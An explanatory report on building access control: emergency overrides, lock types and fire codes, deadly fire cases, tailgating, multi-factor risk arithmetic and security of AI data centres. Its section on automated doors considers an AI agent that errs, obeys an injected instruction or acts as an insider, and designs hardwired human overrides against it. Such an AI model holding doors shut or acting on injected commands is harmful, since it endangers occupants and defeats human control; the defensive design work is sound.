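Daniel could still reach the server room if an employee opened it for him. Every building has overrides like this, which open or lock a door without the normal identity check. A lawful system needs them because people still have to get through when a fire leaves no time for the check, or when the power or the reader fails. Ruth may also come to work with her hand in plaster, and some of her colleagues may have fingertips that the sensor never reads well. If 1% of 400 employees have such fingertips, four people need another way in every morning.

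| Override | Who may use it | What it bypasses | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exit from inside | Anyone inside | The reader and the controller's decision | At most, that the door opened |
| Release on fire alarm | Everyone, once the alarm starts | Every identity check at the released doors | The time of the alarm, but not who passed |
| Power loss at a fail-safe lock | Everyone | The reader, the controller and the lock | Possibly a gap in the log |
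| Mechanical key | Whoever holds the key | The whole electronic system | None, unless a door switch or key register catches it |
| Guard release | The guard on duty | The reader, which the guard's judgement replaces | The guard's login and the time |
| Emergency account | A few administrators | The normal login or approval | The account's name, which several people may share |
| Duress signal | An employee under threat | Nothing, since the door opens as usual | A normal entry and a silent alarm |

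Few of these records show who went through the door. After a theft, an investigator may find only that the door was opened at 3.12 without a badge.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure locks

A fail-safe lock opens when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked from outside. Locksmith Ledger's *Code Requirements for Electromagnetic Locks* explains that the magnet in a magnetic lock grips a metal plate on the door only while it has power, so these locks are always fail-safe. Electric strikes come in both forms.

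A fail-secure lock doesn't have to trap anyone inside. If Ruth's laboratory has a fail-secure strike and an ordinary handle on the inside, she can still leave during a power cut by turning the handle, but nobody outside can enter without a key. This is the better choice for many doors, but firefighters also need a key, so many buildings keep one for them in a secure box near the entrance. Doors off a staircase are a special case because people who meet smoke on the way down may need to get back onto another floor.

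A magnetic lock has no such mechanical release. The door opens only when the lock loses power, so building codes regulate what cuts the power and how reliably it must do so.

### What the codes require

Two model codes dominate in the United States: the International Building Code (IBC) and NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code of the National Fire Protection Association. States and cities adopt them, often with changes. Both start from the rule that people inside must be able to open an exit door without a key, special knowledge or special effort. The International Code Council's *Doors in the means of egress* lists four kinds of electrical locking that the IBC permits under conditions:

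| Arrangement | Normal way out | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Door hardware release | A handle or bar on the door cuts the power to the lock | The lock opens if the power fails |
| Sensor release | A sensor detects somebody approaching, with a push button as backup | The lock opens on a fire alarm or power failure |
| Delayed egress | The person pushes, an alarm sounds, and the door opens after 15 or 30 seconds | The door opens without delay |
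| Controlled egress | Staff open the door for patients | The lock normally opens when sprinklers or smoke detectors operate |

These rules are meant to work for people who are panicking or in the dark. *E52-21* (Woestman, 2022), a proposal to amend the IBC, quotes the requirement that a door's release hardware must have an obvious method of operation that people can use in any lighting. The version of the code published by the City of Steamboat Springs, Colorado, requires the backup button for a sensor-released door to be 40 to 48 inches above the floor. Pressing the button must cut the lock's power directly, independently of the access control electronics, for at least 30 seconds. Under the 2021 text in iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Electromagnetic Locks* (2022), the door must also stay unlocked after a fire alarm until someone resets the alarm system.

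These sensor rules don't apply to every door with a badge reader. The section's title was changed because the old one, "Access Controlled Egress Doors", misled some people, according to iDigHardware, a website on door codes. If Ruth can always leave by turning a handle that withdraws the latch, the badge reader outside doesn't affect her escape.

Delayed egress is a compromise for places such as shops, where a thief might run out through a fire exit. A guard walking fast, at two metres a second, can cover 30 metres during the 15-second delay. iDigHardware's *Decoded Delayed Egress Locks* (2026) gives the wording of the sign both codes require: "PUSH UNTIL ALARM SOUNDS. DOOR CAN BE OPENED IN 15 SECONDS." According to Locksmith Ledger's *Problem Solver*, nobody can stop the countdown once it starts, and someone must rearm the lock by hand afterwards. New York City's code, as American Legal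 Publishing reproduces it, bars these locks from places of assembly, schools, factories and high-hazard buildings, with a possible exception for museums.

Controlled egress is the type of locking that most restricts people from leaving. The IBC limits it to care settings where patients' clinical needs require containment, and the building must have sprinklers or smoke detection throughout, according to iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Controlled Egress Locks in Health Care* (2022). One example is a ward for people with dementia who might wander into traffic. Staff need a remote switch that directly cuts power to the lock, and a person can be required to pass through no more than one such door before reaching an exit (iDigHardware, 2015). Psychiatric units and maternity wards with systems against infant abduction may be exempt from automatic unlocking, so patients there depend on staff to let them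 out.

NFPA 101 has similar rules. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Door locking requirements in NFPA 101* says that when a health care building uses access control to restrict exit through a door, the door must have a sensor on the inside and unlock automatically when the power fails. It also says the code allows health care buildings to lock doors that are not part of a required escape route.

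The European counterpart, EN 13637, is a product standard that governs how manufacturers make and test electrically controlled exits, while national rules determine where a building may use them. EVS (2015), the Estonian standards body, says these exits need at least an element for requesting release, an electrical lock, and a controller that powers and connects them. The standard also provides for a time delay and a "denied exit" mode, according to the Door and Hardware Federation's *Electrically controlled exit systems for use on escape routes BS EN 13637:2015* (2022). ASSA ABLOY's *EU standard 13637* notes that in Germany the building authority must approve functions that depart from the national guideline.

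### Exits that failed in a fire

On 22 June 2026, a fire in Lucknow, India, killed 15 people in a building that housed an animation training centre. *One Staircase, Failed Biometric Gate* (Banerjee, 2026) reports that a thumbprint system controlled the main entrance and that, according to survivors, it stopped working after the fire began. One survivor, Mohammad Asif, said there was no electricity, the fingerprint system was not working and the door would not open (*Locked exits, panic calls and failed biometric system*, The Statesman, 2026).

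It is unclear how many deaths the gate caused. The British Safety Council's *India's fire safety problem* cites another interview in which Asif described spending several seconds trying to operate the lock. He also said some people reached a different exit but found the staircase full of smoke. The Wire's *Eyewitnesses of Lucknow Fire Point to Lack of Escape Routes* reports that smoke stopped an injured student from using the main exit. The building had a single staircase and a locked roof door. All 15 victims died from inhaling smoke, according to ThePrint's *Smoke inhalation, not flames, killed all 15 in Lucknow fire* (2026). These accounts come from witnesses and early inquiries. The official investigators filed their report with India's Supreme Court in September (Amar Ujala's *अलीगंज अग्निकांड* (2026)).

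A working gate would not have cleared the smoke from the stairs. A fingerprint reader is also a poor exit device even when it works, because people have to use it one at a time. If each of the roughly 30 people in the building had needed three seconds at the reader, the last would have waited a minute and a half.

Police described a similar failure after the 2012 fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi. An official quoted by NDTV said the only exit had an electronic lock that failed when the fire cut the power. He also called the fire "definitely accidental", but a court later convicted two men of arson, so his early account of the door may be unreliable too.

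Ordinary locks can be just as dangerous. *Door of Swiss Bar Where 40 Died in Fire Was Locked* (Benrath-Wright and Miller, 2026) reports that a locked service door may have hindered escape from the bar fire that killed 40 people in Crans-Montana, Switzerland, on New Year's Eve. Electronic locks can even be safer. After a locked exit caused problems in a rest-home fire, Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Heads Up 002 Auck Rest Home* suggested electronic locks that release automatically when the fire alarm activates.

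The codes put escape above security because a door that stays shut may kill everyone behind it within minutes, whereas one that opens needlessly may let in a thief. Checking identity on the way out also does little good, since the check is mainly meant to keep strangers from coming in.

### A second entrance

An override is a second entrance, only as secure as the key, guard or account that controls it. Suppose a fingerprint reader accepts one impostor in 10,000, but the guard who helps people with forgotten badges lets in one impostor in 20. An impostor who knows this will go to the guard, where the chance of getting in is 500 times higher and a better reader would not reduce it. NPSA's warning about a weak alternative route for people who cannot use the biometric applies to every override.

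A mechanical key doesn't expire, and an administrator can't cancel it remotely. If someone loses a master key, the employer may have to change every lock it opens. Employers can reduce this risk by issuing few master keys and keeping them in a cabinet that records who takes each one. The door switch also helps, because the system should log an opening by key as a forced door.

When a fire alarm unlocks the doors, people can get in as well as out. Where building and fire codes allow, the employer can reduce this risk by using fail-secure locks with inside handles that always open the door, so that an alarm need not unlock the outside. Staff can watch any entrances that do unlock during an evacuation. Afterwards, somebody should search sensitive rooms and check that every door locked again when the alarm was reset.

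Guards need a procedure they can follow under pressure. When an employee forgets her badge, the guard can compare her face with the photograph on file, call her manager on a known number, and issue a badge that expires that evening. The guard should also log her name and the reason, since the system records only which guard released the door.

Emergency accounts let administrators in when the normal login fails or the usual person is away. They tend to be powerful and rarely used, so nobody may notice when one is stolen or forgotten. The five old accounts with fixed passwords in dormakaba's exos software are an example of this risk. An employer should give each emergency account a long random password, store the password in a sealed place, set an alert for any use of the account, and change the password after each use.

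If someone forces an employee to open a door, the employee can use a duress signal, such as a special PIN. The door opens normally, because the employee could get hurt if it stayed shut, and the system silently alerts the guards. This protects the employee more than the room. It depends on a frightened employee remembering a code they may never have used, and on somebody responding to the alarm.

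### Following people in, and asking them

An intruder may not need a formal override if an employee holds the door. Following an authorised person through is called tailgating. Reliable figures on how often it happens are hard to obtain because the log shows one badge and one opening however many people walk in.

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning about such tricks, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37% of those the researchers had warned beforehand. Claiming authority made no significant difference.

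The warning clearly helped, but an intruder can ask more than one person. If each employee has a 37% chance of agreeing, and the answers are independent, a stranger who asks three people has a 75% chance of getting at least one key (1 − 0.63³). If the first person to refuse also reports the stranger, and a guard comes at once, the chance stays at 37%. Training should teach people to both refuse and report suspicious requests. The experiment involved office keys, so the rates may differ for holding a door or handing over a vault key.

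Physical barriers against tailgating don't depend on anyone's willingness to confront a stranger:

- A turnstile admits one person per badge, although a low one needs a guard nearby.
- A security vestibule has two doors that don't open at the same time, and a sensor or camera checks that only one person is between them. It must still let people out in a fire.
- Cameras or sensors that count people can raise an alarm when two enter on one badge, but only after the second is inside.
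- Anti-passback can expose somebody who followed a colleague in and later uses a badge to leave, because the system has no record of that badge entering.

The best way to protect staff from deceptive requests for entry is a rule that leaves them nothing to decide. If every visitor must go to reception, Ruth can politely send a stranger with a heavy box there without judging whether he is honest. Her employer has to support her when the person she turns away is a director. The same rule protects a guard who hears a cloned voice on the intercom.

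### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021 a network failure took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours. An employee told Krebs on Security (2021), through an intermediary, that a routine update to BGP, the system networks use to share routes with each other, had gone wrong. The error also cut off Facebook's mostly remote staff from the tools they needed to reverse it.

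SFist's *Facebook Employee ID Badges Weren't Even Working* (2021) reproduces a message from the New York Times reporter Sheera Frenkel, who wrote that Facebook employees could not enter buildings to assess the outage because their badges weren't working. Popular Science's *What we know about why Facebook went down* (2021) adds that staff had trouble with conference rooms and that the problem kept security engineers out of server rooms.

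Facebook (2021) gave a somewhat different explanation, attributing the delay to deliberate security without blaming failed badges. Its main network and its separate backup access were both down, so it sent engineers to the data centres. These are "hard to get into" by design, and activating the secure access procedures took extra time. SFist also found anonymous posts, supposedly from employees, saying their badges still worked. A story that staff had to cut their way in with an angle grinder is probably false, since MSPoweruser's *Facebook explains the reason for yesterday's 6 hr outage* (2021) reports that Facebook denied it.

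If the badges did fail, the most likely reason is that some doors needed a server they could no longer reach. Controllers are supposed to use their local copy of the database when the network or server fails, according to a commenter on Schneier on Security's *Facebook Is Down* (2021) who said they had installed many such systems. Owners can check whether theirs do by disconnecting the server for an hour and trying the doors.

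Getting through the door was only part of the problem. One supposed employee wrote on Reddit that the people with physical access to the routers did not know how to log in to them. An emergency key is little use unless someone who can make the repair can reach it. Staff also need a copy of the instructions that they can read when the network is down.

### Keeping authority over automated doors

Narrow permissions and fixed rules limit what an AI agent can do with the doors. But software can fail, and an intruder may take it over, so people also need a way to open doors that no software can block. The codes already apply this principle by requiring a button or switch that directly cuts power to the lock.

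For a magnetic lock, an installer can achieve this by putting three switches in a row on the wire that powers the magnet. The controller operates the first, the fire alarm system the second, and a push button beside the door the third. Current reaches the magnet only if all three are closed:

door held shut = controller switch closed AND alarm switch closed AND button switch closed

An AI system that commands the controller can open or close only the first switch, so it can release the door but can't hold it shut after the fire alarm activates or somebody presses the button. The alarm and the button work equally well whether the AI system has made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or stopped responding.

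An exit button can look like an emergency release but only send a request to the controller. The software still controls whether the door opens, so the button is not a true override. An easy test is to switch off the access server and the controller, leave the locks powered, and check that every exit still opens from inside.

The fire alarm needs the same independence, because if the agent can silence it or change its settings, it can stop the automatic release. The door also needs a handle or button that works without the alarm, because the alarm may fail to sound, as Asif said happened in Lucknow.

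Cutting the power unlocks only fail-safe doors. A fail-secure door needs a mechanical handle on the inside and a key for rescuers on the outside, and the agent should not control the cabinet that holds the key. Staff may also need to keep a door locked when the software tries to unlock it, for instance if an intruder has taken over the server. A key-operated lock can keep the door shut, provided the inside handle still works so that nobody can lock colleagues in.

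Finally, the people on duty need permission in advance to use these controls. A guard who must ask the agent, or wait for a manager to answer the phone, does not really have an override. Every shift should include someone who knows where the keys are, can disable the agent's account and has practised both. The guard should record the reason afterwards, because recording it must not delay opening the door.

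## One factor or several

A door that relies on a fingerprint alone becomes less secure as the building takes on more staff, because each new employee adds a template that a stranger's finger might match by chance.

### How false matches grow with the number enrolled

If comparisons are independent, a stranger's chance of at least one false match in a search of N people is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. With 1,000 people enrolled and an FMR of one in 10,000, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

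| People enrolled | Search, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Search, FMR 1 in a million | One-to-one check, FMR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The last column stays the same because the system uses the badge to select the template. At a site with 1,000 people, requiring a badge cuts the chance of a false match by a factor of about 950, and the stranger also has to get a badge.

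Real comparisons aren't fully independent, since some fingers resemble many others. This hardly changes the average chance of at least one match, which can't exceed N × FMR (10% here) no matter how the errors cluster. But clustering helps an intruder who has a common pattern or makes one, as with MasterPrints.

Large databases also cause mix-ups among employees. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, so an FMR of one in 10,000 implies about 50 pairs of colleagues whose fingers match. If Ruth is in one of those pairs, the software will usually still identify her correctly, because her own template gives a higher score than her colleague's. But if she presses her finger badly, the software may log her colleague's name and apply his permissions.

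The owner could tighten the threshold instead of issuing badges. To reduce the risk of a false match in a 1,000-person search to one in 10,000, the FMR for each comparison would have to fall to about one in 10 million, and the reader would then reject more authorized people. Typing an employee number would also make the check one-to-one, but colleagues often know each other's numbers, and an intruder could type a different one at each try.

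### A made-up attack

A chance match is only one way in. Suppose an intruder wants to get into Ruth's laboratory and has these advantages:

- A fake of Ruth's finger passes 16.5% of the time, the rate for the best-balanced fingerprint system in LivDet2025.
- The intruder can get a working copy of her badge 20% of the time.
- The intruder controls the management server 5% of the time, and can then register as a new cardholder.

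The last two figures are invented, and we assume for now that all three events are independent. If the door requires only a fingerprint, the intruder stays out when the fake fails and the server is secure. This happens 0.835 × 0.95 = 79.3% of the time, so the intruder gets in the other 20.7%.

If the door requires both the finger and the badge, the intruder can pass the reader 0.165 × 0.2 = 3.3% of the time, and the door fails 1 − 0.967 × 0.95 = 8.1% of the time. Adding the badge cuts the risk at the reader to a fifth of what it was with the finger alone, but it cuts the total risk only to about two-fifths, because a false record on the server defeats both factors. Cases where the intruder controls the server make up 5 of the 8.1 percentage points.

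The same method gives the results for other doors. The fifth row assumes that the intruder knows Ruth's PIN 10% of the time.

| What the door requires | Intruder passes the reader | Door fails overall |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | 20% | 24% |
| Finger | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| Finger or badge | 33.2% | 36.5% |
| Finger and badge | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| Finger, badge and PIN | 0.33% | 5.3% |
| Finger and badge, with the server risk cut to 1% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

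Adding a PIN helps less than securing the server, because extra factors can't bring the total below 5% while the server is that weak. The employer would do better to fix the kind of server flaws that SEC Consult found before buying keypads.

A door that accepts either a fingerprint or a badge is less secure than a door that accepts only one of them, because an intruder can attack whichever is easier to defeat. An owner can create such a door by accident, for example by letting people use a badge alone when the fingerprint reader rejects them. Any override that skips both factors weakens the door in the same way, by giving the intruder another option.

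### Factors that fail together

Multiplying 16.5% by 20% is correct only if getting the badge doesn't make the finger easier to fake. The general rule is:

P(both) = P(badge) × P(finger, given the badge)

Ruth handles her badge every day, so it probably has her fingerprints on it. If a thief who has the badge can make a passable fake finger half the time, the chance of passing the reader is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and the door fails 14.5% of the time instead of 8.1%. If everyone who could fake the finger could also get the badge, the door would fail 20.7% of the time, the same as if no badge were required.

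The chances of defeating each factor can be multiplied together only if the factors fail independently. They can share a weakness in the equipment as well as in Ruth's coat pocket. Jones and colleagues call the server the "source of truth" for the entire system, so a false entry there affects every door and every factor. An unencrypted cable to the controller can carry the result of all the checks as a single number that an intruder can replay. A dishonest clerk who both issues badges and enrols fingerprints can give a stranger a badge and enrol the stranger's fingerprint to match.

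To find weaknesses that two factors share, the owner can ask what single theft, bribe or software fault would defeat both. One remedy is to have one employee issue the badge and another supervise the biometric enrolment, with neither able to edit the server's records alone.

### What official guidance asks for

In their guidelines for US federal buildings, Ferraiolo and colleagues ask for one factor in controlled areas, two in limited areas and three in exclusion areas. They count only the factors the door has verified, which may be fewer than the person presented. NIST's *PIV Cardholder Authentication*, part of the federal card standard FIPS 201-3, rates how much confidence each method gives.

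| What happens at the door | Factors | Confidence in identity |
|---|---|---|
| The card answers a challenge with its secret key | 1 | Some |
| Ruth enters her PIN, and the reader compares her finger with a template from the card | 1 | Medium |
| The same, while an attendant watches | 2 | High |
| The card compares her finger with its own template and proves that it is genuine | 2 | High |
| Ruth's PIN unlocks a secret key on the card, which answers a challenge | 2 | High |
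| The card answers a challenge, and Ruth gives her PIN and finger | 3 | Not rated as a combination |

In the second row, Ruth presents a card, a PIN and a finger but gets credit for only one factor. The door hasn't checked that the card is genuine. It relies on the card to check the PIN, and a counterfeit card could approve any PIN. The template carries the issuer's digital signature, so the finger is the only factor the door itself verifies. An owner who has bought a "three-factor" reader should find out which of these checks it performs.

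A person doesn't have to present every factor at the same door. Ruth could use her card's secret key at the front entrance, her finger at the laboratory wing, and her card and PIN at the server room, so she would have given all three factors before entering the most sensitive room. Ferraiolo and colleagues allow this only if the building prevents people from following each other through the outer doors, or if the system checks that the same person recently went through those doors.

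The guidelines also set the requirement for each area rather than for the whole building. Even a site at the highest federal security level may have a visitor centre with an open public entrance. In Ruth's building, 400 people might need one factor at the front, while only the dozen who work in the server room need three. This avoids most of the cost and delay of requiring three factors at every door.

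For digital logins, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are stricter and permit a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, something the person has. One reason is that the false match rate (FMR) doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. Other reasons are that faces and fingerprints aren't secrets, and that few systems can replace a stolen template as easily as a password.

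NIST also recommends that fewer than 7% of impostors' fakes get through the whole system. The 16.5% in the made-up attack is more than twice that. Even at 7%, an intruder who made five independent tries would have about a 30% chance of getting in, which is a good reason to require something besides a fingerprint. NIST's guidelines don't allow voice as a biometric.

Door owners don't have to follow these rules. NIST states that the guidelines cover access to online services and don't specifically address physical access, although organisations may apply them to it where appropriate. A fake finger works the same way at a door as at a laptop, so the argument for a second factor applies well to doors. The numerical limits are less suited to them, because an intruder has to be there in person, possibly in view of a guard.

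### Layers beyond the reader

**Matching on the card.** An on-card fingerprint check makes a badge much harder to copy, so the intruder has to steal the real one. If that cuts the intruder's chance of having a working badge from 20% to 5%, the door in the made-up attack fails 5.8% of the time instead of 8.1%. The fingerprint check doesn't show whether the employer has cancelled the card, so the system must check that separately. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend refreshing stored card statuses at least every 24 hours, but a thief could still use a cancelled card for most of a day. On-card matching is also optional for PIV cards, so a building that admits staff from several agencies can't rely on it alone.

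A one-person portal, such as a turnstile or vestibule, matters most where an inner door relies on a check at an outer one. Suppose the front entrance checks badges and the laboratory checks only fingers. If the intruder has a 20% chance of passing the badge check, and can otherwise follow somebody through half the time, the chance of getting inside is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The chance of passing both doors is then 9.9%, three times what it would be without tailgating.

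Checking the log for a recent entry is cheaper than building a portal, but it is a weaker defence. If the intruder follows someone in and presents a fake of Ruth's finger at the laboratory, the system will look for her entry at the front door. On most working days it will find one, because Ruth herself came in at 7.40, so the check works best on days when she is away.

Suppose the laboratory has a motion-sensor alarm on a separate network, which staff set at night and turn off with a code on its own keypad. The alarm will detect an intruder even if the door has accepted a valid badge. If guards respond in time to 80% of intrusions, the alarm cuts the overall risk from 8.1% to 1.6%.

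That result requires the alarm to have its own server and network. If the door server can switch off the alarm, it stops only intruders who come through the reader, and the risk is 5.6%. Buying both systems as one package can therefore remove most of the benefit. A night alarm also gives no protection during the day, when the laboratory is occupied.

A guard is more useful watching the fingerprint reader than looking at badges. Ferraiolo and colleagues count an extra authentication factor when a guard watches the reader, because the guard can spot a fake finger, an odd-looking card or somebody opening the reader's case. NIST says that visual inspection of a card alone gives little or no confidence in the holder's identity. Counterfeits are easy to print, and a busy guard may barely glance at them.

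Under a two-person rule, nobody may enter or stay in a room alone, so an outsider would need to imitate two people. If each attempt had a 3.3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, both would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The server risk would still keep the total risk at 5.1%, unless the second person noticed that their companion was a stranger.

The two-person rule mainly helps against insiders, who already have a valid badge and the right finger. Under the rule, a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. People choose their accomplices, so the chance of collusion isn't simply the square of the chance that one employee is dishonest. The employer can make collusion harder by assigning the pairs and changing them.

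### Delay, cost and false rejections

Reitan notes that higher security often introduces friction. Some of that friction is delay. A cryptographic challenge takes longer than reading a fixed number, and Ferraiolo and colleagues devote an appendix to speeding it up. A portal is slower still. If each person takes eight seconds, 400 people need about 53 minutes to pass through one portal, or 13 with four.

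Extra factors also give genuine users more ways to fail. Suppose 3% of fingerprint readings fail, 1% of people have forgotten their badge, and 2% mistype their PIN. If these mistakes are independent, the share who fail at the first try is:

1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 5.9%

Among 400 employees, that is about 24 people each morning, twice as many as with a finger scan alone. Most will get in on the second try, but those without a badge will need help, and the procedure for helping them has to be as secure as the door.

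The failures affect some people more than others. Fingerprint readers most often reject people with worn, dry or scarred fingertips, so manual workers and older people are likely to have trouble with them. Some people have no usable fingerprints. A one-person portal may also reject a wheelchair user or count a guide dog as a second person.

The overall false non-match rate (FNMR) can be low even when the rate for some employees is high. Suppose a reader rejects 2% of readings from most employees, but 40% from the one in 20 who have worn fingertips. The overall FNMR is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, which is within NIST's recommended limit of 5%. The guidelines apply the limit on false matches to every demographic group but don't do the same for false rejections, so a buyer should ask for false rejection rates by group too.

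NIST requires organisations to offer a non-biometric alternative for logins. For doors, Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend the card's secret key with a PIN for people whose fingerprints the system can't use. Those two factors are enough for a limited area, but an exclusion area requires three. An iris reader could supply the third, since a PIV card can also hold iris images.

People are usually the most expensive layer. A guard post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 guards on 40-hour weeks before holidays and sickness. A two-person rule doubles the staff time spent in the room and can leave nobody able to enter when too few authorised people are on site. If three people are authorised and each is on site 80% of the time, at least two are there about 90% of the time. With five authorised people this rises to about 99%, but the employer must vet and trust two more people.

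Security Industry Association (2025) gives an older rule of thumb that physical security for a data centre takes 1% to 1.5% of the construction budget, or $10 million to $15 million for a $1 billion building. This covers only construction, so guards' wages are extra. The association says many projects now need more than the old rule allows, but it represents companies that sell security equipment, so it has an interest in larger budgets.

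### AI data centres

AI data centres are a demanding test of layered entry because they may hold the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes protections against the most capable states. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

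At the doors, their draft calls for:

- construction that follows the applicable parts of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence
- a vestibule at every entry point to prevent tailgating
- the highest of five levels of staff vetting for anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort
- a two-person rule in those areas.

Thiergart and colleagues also try to make the layers fail independently. Data travelling between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. A physical limit on the speed of the outgoing connection is meant to stop thieves from extracting the weights even if other protections fail. If the weights took up a terabyte and the connection carried a megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days. Door controls are still needed because the limit doesn't stop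 somebody from walking out with a storage drive.

This is a voluntary first draft from a non-profit group, although security staff from leading AI companies contributed to it. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They put building requirements first because companies can't meet them at short notice. An owner can replace a reader in an afternoon, but adding a vestibule takes floor space that may already have another use.

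Other guidance is less specific about doors. The Security Industry Association (2026) lists 12 principles for data centres, including overlapping layers "so no single control is a single point of failure". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems until a standard for AI exists. It also warns that physical attacks become more relevant when the adversary is a state.

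The US government's guidance is unfinished. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the computers but leaves the site perimeter, the building and its staff to a separate project. The programme of a NIST workshop on the subject also included talks on the SL5 draft, a less demanding "SL3" standard from the research organisation RAND, and a government framework (NIST, 2026). An operator designing a building now therefore has to choose between drafts and general principles.

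Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as possible insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because agents act autonomously inside the system. They recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions. At a data centre's doors, those actions should include adding a cardholder and switching off an alarm. If one agent could do both, that agent would be a shared weakness, like the server in the made-up attack, and extra factors at the door reader would not help.
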